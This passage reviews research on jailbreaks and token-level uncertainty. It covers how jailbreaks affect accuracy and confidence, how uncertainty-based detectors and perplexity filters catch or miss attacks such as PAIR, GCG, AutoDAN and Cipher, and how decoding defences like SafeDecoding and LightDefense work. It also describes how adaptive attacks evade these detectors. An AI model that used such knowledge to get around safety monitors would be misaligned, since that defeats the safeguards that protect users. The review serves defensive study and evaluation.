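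For the answers that were now wrong, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens at that position, and semantic entropy. The first two use only the token where the model commits to an answer, so averaging across tokens can't explain a high score. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

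Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its wrong answers score as more certain. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Larger size didn't help either, since Gemma 2's wrong answers scored as at least as certain with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

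These confident errors seem to be tied to particular questions. If they were just wrong answers that scored highly by chance, they should fall on different questions each time. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27% (the number of shared questions divided by the number in either set). Random sets of wrong answers of the same size overlapped by under 4%.

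High-certainty errors also occur when the introductions are less odd. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, used 56 prompts with more natural wording, which human annotators rated as more neutral than jailbreak-style ones. Between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions were still high-certainty. These errors are a small share of a model's answers. With the natural prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of known questions in one dataset, and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so roughly 4% of its answers to known questions were confident errors.

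The follow-up also tested methods that withhold an answer when there are signs that it is wrong. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but poorly on confident errors, where classifiers trained on the model's hidden states did better. This agrees with the results of Tan and colleagues and suggests that the network often contains information about an error that its token probabilities don't reflect.

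Kim and colleagues tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers, such as "I don't know", more often than false answers that expressed no doubt, though readers need little help spotting the uncertain ones. However, Kim and colleagues judged confidence by wording, so an answer could count as confident even if its token probabilities were low.

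Kim and colleagues also reworded each question to see whether any version produced the right answer. About ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors into those where the model could reach the right answer and those where it never did. Detection methods worked least well on the second group, where signals from inside the network were again more informative than the output. Rewording would be harder to use on a jailbroken answer, because the model would probably refuse a plain rewording of the harmful request, leaving no second answer to compare.

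Most of these models are from 2024 and small by current standards. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measures the confidence they state in words instead of their token probabilities. The models usually stated lower confidence when they hallucinated than when they were right, but their confidence in hallucinated answers often remained high. With one setting of a DeepSeek model, average stated confidence was almost the same for right and hallucinated answers.

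### Why a correct and dangerous answer should score as certain

A correct but dangerous answer should score as certain, unlike a false one, because token-level scores don't measure harm. Making the score better at finding errors can help the attacker. Suppose a jailbreak produces 100 dangerous answers, of which 60 are accurate and 40 contain a mistake that makes them useless. A system hides the 40 answers with the lowest confidence. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, the system hides 40 at random, and the attacker gets about 36 accurate answers and 24 useless ones. If the score is perfect, the system hides the 40 useless answers, and the attacker gets all 60 accurate ones.

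Some answers are harmful because they are wrong, as when a model tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose. A good confidence score would give some protection against such errors, but none against someone who wants accurate information for a harmful purpose, which is the situation most safety training against harmful requests is meant to address.

Harmful answers could still have unusual scores indirectly, for example because the prompts that produce them are strange. The effect would depend on the attack and the model, so researchers would have to measure it in each case.

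### Whether jailbroken answers are less accurate

How much a jailbreak should lower a model's confidence score depends on whether it makes the answers worse. Shorinwa and colleagues claim that jailbreaks sometimes lead to non-factual responses. This is hard to test on harmful requests, because judging an answer such as a bomb design takes expertise, and researchers seldom have a version of the model without safety training for comparison.

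Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and competition problems from the MATH benchmark. In some tests they gave the model fixed instructions to refuse the topic, and in others they fine-tuned it to refuse. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and counted how many answers were right.

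The researchers relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training to make it refuse mathematics problems. They reworded the problems to mention things like weapons but kept the numbers the same, and the model usually refused them. Rewording alone might make a problem harder, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

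The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

Jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

Here A₀ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and A₁ is its accuracy under the jailbreak on the questions it didn't refuse. A model that went from 80% to 60% would have a tax of 25%. A₁ excludes refusals because otherwise a jailbreak that often failed to get past them would look like one that makes the model's answers less accurate.

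| Attack | Model and task | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that cancels the order to refuse | Llama 3.1 70B, biosecurity and GSM8K | None |
| Fine-tuning, or many examples of compliance in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, biosecurity and GSM8K | Little |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | Up to 91% |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest MATH problems | More than 80% |
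| TAP, a variant of PAIR, and translation into other languages | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest MATH problems | More than 40% |
| Largest loss from any attack | Claude 3.5 Haiku, reworded mathematics | Up to 26% |

Before the attacks, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems, which are written for schoolchildren, so a tax of 91% means it solved roughly 8% afterwards. It still produced an answer with its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but mixed up a worker's pay rises and reached 7 instead of 20.

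Only some attacks caused the loss in accuracy. Others left accuracy almost intact in the same models, so learning to refuse hadn't destroyed their ability to solve the problems. Attacks that use a model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy the most, even though the researchers told that model not to change the question itself. The new context plausibly distracts the model answering the question, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. An attack's success rate didn't predict how much it reduced accuracy. The loss didn't shrink with model size or grow with problem difficulty.

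The very large losses come from models that learned to refuse mathematics for the experiment. The loss of up to 26% in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably better indicates what happens with real safety training, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

Earlier findings were mixed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, tests for the StrongREJECT benchmark had shown in 2024 that jailbreaks lower a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tests for AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, showed little loss but covered only one jailbreak. More recently, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) argues that the strongest models keep their capabilities when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues attacked only models from 2024, so their figures may overstate the loss in current systems.

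### Accuracy and confidence on the same answers

A loss of accuracy makes a confidence score misleading only if the score doesn't fall with it. Suppose a model is right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 0.90, a gap of 0.04. A jailbreak then cuts its accuracy to 8%. If the average confidence stays at 0.90, the gap grows to 0.82 and the score is badly wrong. If the average confidence falls to 0.10, the gap is 0.02, slightly better calibrated than before. The accuracy figures in *The Jailbreak Tax* are compatible with both outcomes.

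None of these studies measures both the accuracy and the token-level confidence of the same jailbroken answers. Nikolić and colleagues measured the accuracy of jailbroken answers but not their confidence, while Simhi and colleagues measured both, but without jailbreaks. The claim that jailbreaks make false answers look certain therefore combines findings from different experiments.

The closest test is in Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025). *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* added an instruction to answer confidently before ordinary trivia and mathematics questions, then measured how well up to 19 uncertainty methods still separated right answers from wrong ones. Performance dropped on several datasets. Methods that use token probabilities suffered most in GPT-4o-mini, and those that compare repeated answers were more resistant. Typos in the question had little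 effect, and neither did earlier conversation in most cases, so the methods weren't fragile to every change in the prompt. However, this was not a test of jailbreaks, because the questions were harmless and the model had no reason to refuse them.

Bakman and colleagues also found that a threshold set on one kind of question can be less accurate on another, which would affect any system with a fixed threshold. They set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on trivia questions. For Llama 3 8B and a score equivalent to mean surprisal, that share missed the target by an average of 3 percentage points when they set the threshold on similar trivia, and by 10 points when they set it on mathematics. For a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, the average error rose from 3.5 to 25.5 points. Jailbreak prompts probably differ from the questions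 a developer would normally use to set a threshold at least as much as trivia differs from mathematics.

The missing experiment looks feasible because the Llama models in *The Jailbreak Tax* are open-weight, which makes their token probabilities available, and the benchmark is public. Researchers could rerun the attacks and record the probability the model gives to the final number or letter of each answer, since averaging in the reasoning tokens would dilute it. They could then compare AUROC and calibration error on the same questions with and without the attacks to see whether the score still separates right answers from wrong ones.

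## Detecting jailbreaks by the uncertainty of the answer

If a jailbreak moves only part of the probability from refusal to compliance, the model's uncertainty should rise, and a monitor could use that rise to flag jailbreaks. Several research groups have measured such a rise, and some have built detectors based on it. The detectors work well on some models, but on others, certain attacks leave the model more confident than it is on harmless requests.

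### An early test on Llama 2

Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, ran one of the first tests. They used the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and three requests that the model refuses: one for bomb-making steps, one about fake news and one about a white supremacist website. They reworded each request in needlessly complicated language until the model seldom refused it. For each version they sampled 25 answers of up to 600 tokens and estimated the predictive entropy, which is the entropy over whole answers:

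H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), over all possible answers y to the prompt x

They then had the larger model shorten and simplify the reworded requests, and measured the entropy again.

| Request | Model | Plain | Reworded | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 7B | 164 | 339 | 213 |
| Fake news | 70B | 95 | 261 | 121 |
| Bomb | 7B | 144 | 311 | 182 |
| Bomb | 70B | 90 | 247 | 93 |
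| Racist website | 7B | 119 | 390 | 146 |
| Racist website | 70B | 79 | 287 | 132 |

The rewording multiplied the entropy by between 2.1 and 3.6, and simplifying the request undid most of the rise.

Answer length may explain part of this. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the entropy at a single position can't exceed log 32,000, or about 10.4. Values this large must be totals over the answer, and totals tend to grow with length. Compliant answers may well have been longer than refusals, but the paper doesn't give their lengths.

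The experiment also compared refusals with compliant answers and included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty can separate jailbroken answers from ordinary ones, as a useful detector must. A stock refusal is among the most predictable things a safety-trained model writes, and almost any real answer would look uncertain next to it. Steindl and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three prompts and one type of attack.

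### How SENTRY scores an answer

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, turned the idea into a detector called SENTRY. It scores only the first ten tokens of each answer, so the answer's length affects the score much less. The researchers included harmless requests in their tests. They expected low uncertainty on these and on plainly harmful requests, which safety training teaches a model to refuse. They expected higher uncertainty in jailbroken answers, because these contain sequences of tokens that were rare in training.

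The score is called TokenSAR, for "token-level shifting attention to relevance", and other researchers devised it to detect hallucinations. Because a plain average can hide doubt about an important token, TokenSAR weights each token by how much it matters. It estimates this by deleting the token and comparing the sentence's meaning before and after:

Rᵢ = 1 − |similarity(s, s without token i)|

It then scales these relevances to add up to one and uses them as weights:

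wᵢ = Rᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼ

TokenSAR = −Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ

Here s is the sentence that contains token i, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave that token. In the earlier example "It opened in 1932", the four words had surprisals of 0.22, 0.11, 0.01 and 0.51. Suppose their relevances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30, which makes the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. TokenSAR is then 0.35, higher than the mean surprisal of 0.21, because the year has most of the weight.

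SENTRY measures the similarity of two sentences by comparing the averages of their word vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode what words mean. The original method used a neural network to compare the sentences directly. On Llama 3 8B, the simpler measure better separated jailbroken answers, which typically scored 0.45, from harmless ones, which scored 0.13. The scores with the network were 0.31 and 0.19.

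The paper calls −log pᵢ the entropy of a token, and the sum over the answer its predictive entropy. Both are surprisals of the tokens the model produced, whereas entropy averages surprisal over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. Its surprisal is 0.69 whether the remaining probability belongs to one other token or is spread evenly over a thousand, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 4.15 in the second. SENTRY's full name also includes the term "semantic entropy", but the detector doesn't sample several answers or sort them by meaning.

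The researchers started with 250 tokens per answer and found that ten separated the classes almost as well. This fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, and it means the check needs little compute. They didn't go below ten because the keyword search they used to detect refusals needs enough text to work.

The first test set had three classes of prompt, with 50 prompts in each. The benign prompts were ordinary requests written by another model, DeepSeek-V3. The malicious prompts were plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, and the adversarial prompts were harmful requests with a jailbreak added. A second set of 600 prompts used XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts are meant to resemble unsafe ones. It contained 200 safe prompts, 200 unsafe ones, and the same 200 unsafe ones with a jailbreak added.

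### Where SENTRY works and where it fails

Each TokenSAR score in the table is the average of the middle half of the scores for the 50 prompts in that class. The last column is the share of adversarial prompts that the model didn't refuse, according to the keyword search.

| Model | Benign | Malicious | Adversarial | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
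| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

In the first six models, uncertainty scores were about three to eight times as high for answers to adversarial prompts as for answers to benign ones. For Llama 3 8B, the scores correspond to a typical token probability of 0.64 on adversarial prompts and 0.86 on benign ones.

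Detection fails most clearly on Vicuna. The jailbreak worked on 96% of prompts, yet the answers typically had slightly lower uncertainty scores than harmless ones. A quarter of them scored 0.03 or less, which corresponds to a token probability of at least 0.97. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since it also answered 86% of the plainly harmful requests. They see the rise in uncertainty as a by-product of safety training, so a model with little of it shows no rise. Falcon3 refused every adversarial prompt in this set, so there was no successful attack to detect.

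SENTRY flags any answer that scores above the third quartile of the benign scores, so setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks. The researchers compared SENTRY with plain mean surprisal and with Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard model. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags), with 1 being perfect.

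| Model | SENTRY, 150 prompts | Mean surprisal, 150 prompts | Llama Guard, 150 prompts | SENTRY, 600 prompts | Llama Guard, 600 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
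| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.26 | – | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Falcon3 7B | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.25 |

On the four Llama models, SENTRY and mean surprisal had the same recall, between 0.94 and 1.00. Weighting by relevance raised the precision on three of them, for example from 0.53 to 0.72 on Llama 3 8B, which means fewer false alarms for the same share of attacks caught.

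The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative because a guard model detects harmful content, and the first ten tokens of a jailbroken answer may contain only an agreeable opening. In the smaller test, Llama Guard missed at least half the attacks on every model except Vicuna. But when it flagged an answer it was usually right, and its precision was higher than SENTRY's on every model except Mistral. A fair test would run Llama Guard on the whole answer.

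All 50 adversarial prompts for a given model use the same jailbreak wording, and only the harmful request changes. The larger set reuses that wording, so it tests new requests but no new attacks. The wording includes odd insertions and asks for an unusual style of answer, either of which could make the model less certain how to begin. Neither set contains a harmless request in the same wording, so it is unclear whether the score responds to the jailbreak or just to a strange prompt.

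False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. A threshold at the third quartile necessarily flags a quarter of the benign prompts. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are attacks and SENTRY catches them all, it also flags about 250 harmless requests, so only about 4% of the requests it flags are attacks.

The rate could be higher on other kinds of request. The researchers scored Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from another dataset, and the prompts it answered typically scored 0.24. The threshold from the original 50 benign prompts was 0.21, so SENTRY would probably have flagged about half of the answered prompts or more. Some of these may have been harmful, since the researchers counted every answered prompt as benign. Rubenbauer and colleagues consider the two sets of scores similar enough to conclude that 50 prompts generalise fairly well.

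### Confidence in the first token

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measure the model's confidence using only the first token of the answer, by taking the probability of the most likely candidate. They found that this probability tended to be lower for jailbreak prompts than for harmless ones, and suggest that jailbreaks confuse the model.

Some models put nearly all their probability on one first token whatever the prompt, which makes the raw probability hard to use. The detector therefore adjusts the temperature. In the paper's example, one prompt gives three tokens scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses the order. The detector also puts a short encouraging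 instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before every request.

The next table covers two attacks, AutoDAN and Cipher. AutoDAN searches for readable prompts that make an agreeing answer more probable, and Cipher uses encoded text that safety training didn't cover well. An AUROC above 0.5 means jailbreak prompts tend to get lower confidence than harmless ones. "Confidence" means first-token confidence at the adjusted temperature, and "full" adds the instruction.

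| Model | AutoDAN, confidence | AutoDAN, full | Cipher, confidence | Cipher, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that Vicuna 13B was more confident on the AutoDAN prompt than on the harmless one in 95% of pairs. This contradicts the general claim that jailbreaks confuse the model, but it makes sense for an attack that makes an agreeing opening more probable. Flagging high confidence instead would work on Vicuna but fail on Llama 2, where the same kind of attack lowers confidence. Vicuna is also the model SENTRY failed on, which fits the explanation that models with weak safety training show no rise in uncertainty.

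Most of the improvement comes from the added instruction. For AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B, the instruction raised the AUROC of raw confidence from 0.16 to 0.79, while adjusting the temperature alone raised it only to 0.17. Chen and colleagues explain that the instruction makes a model more confident on harmless requests but has less effect on jailbreak prompts, which take up most of the model's attention. In this case the detector depends mainly on how much the instruction changes the model's confidence on each prompt, not on uncertainty caused by the jailbreak itself. The detector added only 2 seconds to a test run that took 394 seconds without it.

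In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the entropy of the first token for 1,000 benign and attacked inputs and found it was higher for the attacked ones. They explain that only one or two tokens usually have a high probability for a benign input, while an attack adds more candidates. All the attacked inputs were successful jailbreaks, so the comparison is not between answers and refusals.

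One detector is a classifier trained on the surprisals of the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions, or 250 numbers per answer, instead of relying on entropy alone. A classifier can learn that one attack raises uncertainty and another lowers it, which a single threshold can't do. But it must be trained on examples of successful attacks, and it may miss attacks that don't resemble them.

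### Entropy across samples and inside the network

Comparing several sampled answers has worked less well. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a 2026 paper on research carried out by AI agents, describes a project that used semantic entropy to look for jailbreaks but didn't detect them effectively. To explain the failure, the agents then hypothesized that more than 80% of the missed attacks would have many near-identical answers, in at most two clusters of meaning. Measured by semantic entropy, a model that complies the same way every time looks as certain as one that always refuses.

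Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy while the model was still processing the prompt. They applied the model's final scoring step to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to get a next-token distribution at each layer. Average entropy in a middle layer separated harmful prompts from ordinary chat with an AUROC of 0.89 on Qwen, but only 0.67 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma.

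The trend in entropy over the prompt was usually more informative. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of steps at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen and rise on Gemma. The average AUROC over six pairs of datasets was 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

We can learn little about jailbreaks from these results, despite the paper's framing. The harmful prompts came from benchmarks of harmful requests, and the researchers didn't check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without safety training. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, the average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put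 together, not whether it is harmful.

*TERM* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with the entropy of a model's attention, which measures how widely attention is spread over earlier tokens. Attacks can change this entropy only slightly, and it also fluctuates on harmless prompts. The method therefore uses the entropy to decide how strongly to intervene, and doesn't treat it as proof that a prompt is harmful.

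### Filters that score the prompt

A perplexity filter scores the prompt rather than the answer. A reference model calculates the perplexity of the prompt's tokens, and the filter rejects the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. This works against GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised and usually unreadable string to a prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites earlier work showing that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000, far higher than that of normal prose.

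Pratap and colleagues tested such filters against fluent attacks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran each one on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, including the 346 successful jailbreaks. A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered 803 records. The average attack success rate was 11.5% with the filter and 13.3% without any defence.

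The count of 3,000 overstates the evidence, because each prompt appears 30 times. The audit also used different settings from the original filter, which had a threshold of about 1,000 and could pass perplexity and prompt length to a trained classifier. Still, the result fits the developers' own statement that the filter fails on prompts written by people.

Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because fluent attacks have a perplexity within or below the normal range, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also reject most ordinary requests. In tests by Chen and colleagues, prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53, about chance, for one group of hand-written attacks. For Cipher it was below 0.03, meaning that the attack prompts were nearly always more predictable than the harmless ones.

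Scoring the answer can catch some attacks that perplexity filters miss. On the same hand-written attacks, the full first-token method had an AUROC of at least 0.80 on all six models. Perplexity filters did slightly better on GCG's unreadable prompts, so the two methods could complement each other. Rubenbauer and colleagues didn't compare SENTRY with a perplexity filter, which might have caught the odd insertions in their attack prompts.

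### Confident jailbreaks and newer models

Detectors that flag high uncertainty will miss any attack that leaves uncertainty low. This can happen when an attack completely reverses the probabilities, as in the two-outcome example, and it did happen in the Vicuna results. At least one other study reports lower uncertainty for harmful prompts. Flagging very low scores as well wouldn't solve the problem, because stock refusals also score very low. On Llama 2, refusals of plainly harmful requests typically had a TokenSAR score of 0.01. An attacker who knows how a detector works can also optimise prompts to evade it. When Chen and colleagues simulated this on Vicuna 7B, their detector's AUROC fell to 0.48.

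Most of these detectors have only been tried on small or old models. Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2 all date from 2023, and the largest model in the SENTRY tests has 13 billion parameters. Reasoning models are also harder for these detectors, because their first tokens often don't show whether they will refuse. The SENTRY tests included a DeepSeek reasoning model, and at least half of its answers to adversarial prompts scored almost exactly 0.81, perhaps because they began with the same ten tokens. If so, the detector may only have recognised a stock opening produced by one jailbreak.

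Anyone who doesn't run the model also depends on its provider for token probabilities. Rubenbauer and colleagues suggest that SENTRY could work with the log probabilities that OpenAI's interface returns, but they didn't test this, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without log probabilities.

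## Defences that adjust token probabilities during generation

Some defences change the next-token distribution as the model generates text, so that a refusal becomes the most probable opening again. LightDefense uses the model's uncertainty to determine when to intervene. LightDefense reports that harmful prompts make a model less uncertain, whereas SENTRY and the early test on Llama 2 found that jailbreaks make it more uncertain.

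### Raising refusals that are still among the candidates

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that when models were under attack, agreeing openings such as "Sure" had most of the probability, but refusal openings such as "Sorry" were still among the top-ranked tokens. Their defence raises the probability of the refusal tokens using an expert model, which is a copy of the original fine-tuned to refuse. They trained the expert on the original model's responses to 36 harmful requests, keeping only the responses that GPT-4 judged to be effective refusals.

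At each protected step, both models rank the possible next tokens. The defence goes down the two lists until they have at least five tokens in common, and these become the candidates. It gives each candidate x a new weight and rescales the weights to add up to one:

w(x) = p(x) + α × [p_expert(x) − p(x)]

The two models mostly agree on harmless requests, so the weights change little. Suppose that under a jailbreak the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I", the start of "I cannot", 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.80. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, so "Sure" gets a weight of −1.50 and "I" gets 2.30. A negative weight isn't a valid probability, but their software always picked the candidate with the highest weight, so the negative weight just ruled out "Sure". Software that samples at random would have to set negative weights to zero first.

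The defence applies only to the first two tokens, because applying it throughout would be slow and could make the model too cautious with ordinary users. With this limit, it added 7% to the time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell by 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2.

The limit also leaves the rest of the answer unprotected. In 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, the model refused and then complied, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. Their attack success rate can miss these cases because it counts any response with a stock refusal phrase as a failed attack. They also had GPT-4 grade how harmful each response was, which is a better check for them.

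Defences like this also affect token-level uncertainty scores. In the example, the generated token "I" has a surprisal of 3.00 under the original distribution but close to zero under the adjusted one. The same refusal therefore looks either very uncertain or almost certain, depending on which distribution a monitor uses.

### LightDefense's safety direction

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, replace the expert with a fixed table of adjustments. They chose 26 harmful requests, two from each of 13 categories, and collected a refusal and a harmful answer to each. They then averaged the model's token distributions over the first few tokens of the refusals, P⁺, and of the harmful answers, P⁻. The difference is what they call the safety-oriented direction:

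D(x) = P⁺(x) − P⁻(x)

D is positive for a token like "sorry" and negative for one like "sure". The variety of requests matters more than their number. Drawing all 26 requests from one category raised the attack success rate on XSTest from 4% to 10%, while using three or four requests per category instead of two made no difference. One of the 26 requests is "Do I have COVID-19?", so the direction may also include the wording of ordinary medical disclaimers.

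SafeDecoding considers only tokens that both models rank highly. LightDefense pools the model's four most probable tokens with the four that have the highest D, so refusal tokens are available even if the jailbreak has made them very improbable. For the first three tokens of the answer, it computes a new distribution over the pool, with α as the strength of the defence:

P_new(x) = softmax[P(x) + α × D(x)]

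### Two formulas that are not equivalent

Yang and colleagues state that this is equivalent to a second formula:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) × [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α

It isn't. Softmax takes the exponential of its input, so the first formula gives each token a weight of exp[P(x) + αP⁺(x) − αP⁻(x)]. To get the second formula, one has to add logarithms of the probabilities instead:

exp[log P(x) + α log P⁺(x) − α log P⁻(x)] = P(x) × [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α

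The same pair of formulas appears, correctly, in *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an older method that LightDefense cites. DExperts made GPT-2 less toxic by combining its token scores with those of two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. The two formulas are equivalent there because a token's score before softmax is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Exponentiating turns the sum of logarithms into a product, as *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) explains. LightDefense uses probabilities where DExperts uses scores, so its two formulas are not equivalent.

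The two formulas can choose different tokens. In this invented example, α is 4:

| Token | P | P⁺ | P⁻ | P + αD | P × (P⁺/P⁻)^α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Unfortunately | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.126 | 8,000 |

The first formula ranks "Here" above "Unfortunately", and the second reverses that order. The first depends on the absolute difference between P⁺ and P⁻, which is small for any rare token, while the second depends on their ratio, which can be very large even for a rare token.

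The first formula also flattens the distribution when the strength is zero. If the pool has eight tokens and the model gives one of them a probability of 1, softmax lowers that probability to e/(e + 7), or 0.28. Sampling from this distribution would usually start a harmless answer with the wrong word. The good results on harmless requests suggest that this didn't happen. Always taking the top token would avoid the problem, because softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens. Skipping the adjustment at zero strength would also avoid it. Anyone who reimplements the method has to decide which formula to use.

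### How uncertainty sets the strength

To set α, LightDefense measures how much the model's answer changes when the prompt changes slightly. It creates k altered versions of the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, adding meaningless tokens or changing the temperature, and compares the answers:

U = 1 − (1/k) × Σ similarity(answer to the original, answer to version i)

U is 0 if all the answers match the original one and rises towards 1 as they diverge. The strength depends on a threshold τ of 0.6 and a constant β of 4:

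α = 0 if U > τ

α = β × exp(τ − U) if U ≤ τ

In the paper's example, a request for a guide to creating fake news, with an unreadable GCG string attached, has an uncertainty of 0.32 and gets a strength of 5.51. A request for a guide to creating news has an uncertainty of 0.76, which is above the threshold, so its strength is zero. For the first request, the stated settings give 4 × exp(0.28) = 5.29, whereas the published 5.51 equals 4 × exp(0.32). The researchers may have used the uncertainty itself in the exponent instead of its shortfall below the threshold. A threshold of 0.64 would also give 5.51.

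The discrepancy probably has little effect on the results, because the strength is either zero or between 4 and 7.3, and in tests on Vicuna the results were stable once β was at least 3. In practice, the rule is close to an on-off switch that depends on whether the uncertainty falls below the threshold.

The switch is essential to the method. When Yang and colleagues applied a fixed strength to every prompt, Vicuna answered only 62.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 96.2% when the strength depended on uncertainty. The attack success rate was 2% with the fixed strength and 4% with the adaptive one. This is good evidence that the score separates XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones. But the threshold of 0.6 gave the best balance on XSTest itself, so it may work less well on other prompts.

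LightDefense doesn't use a second model, but it has to generate several extra answers before it starts the real one. The reported slowdown of 1% is per generated token, and it is unclear from the paper whether this includes the extra answers. With five extra full-length answers, the model would generate six times as much text.

### Results on two models from 2023

Yang and colleagues tested LightDefense on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. The table gives their figures, including those for SafeDecoding. The first four rows are attack success rates.

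| | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Vicuna, LightDefense | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SafeDecoding | Llama 2, LightDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 0% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
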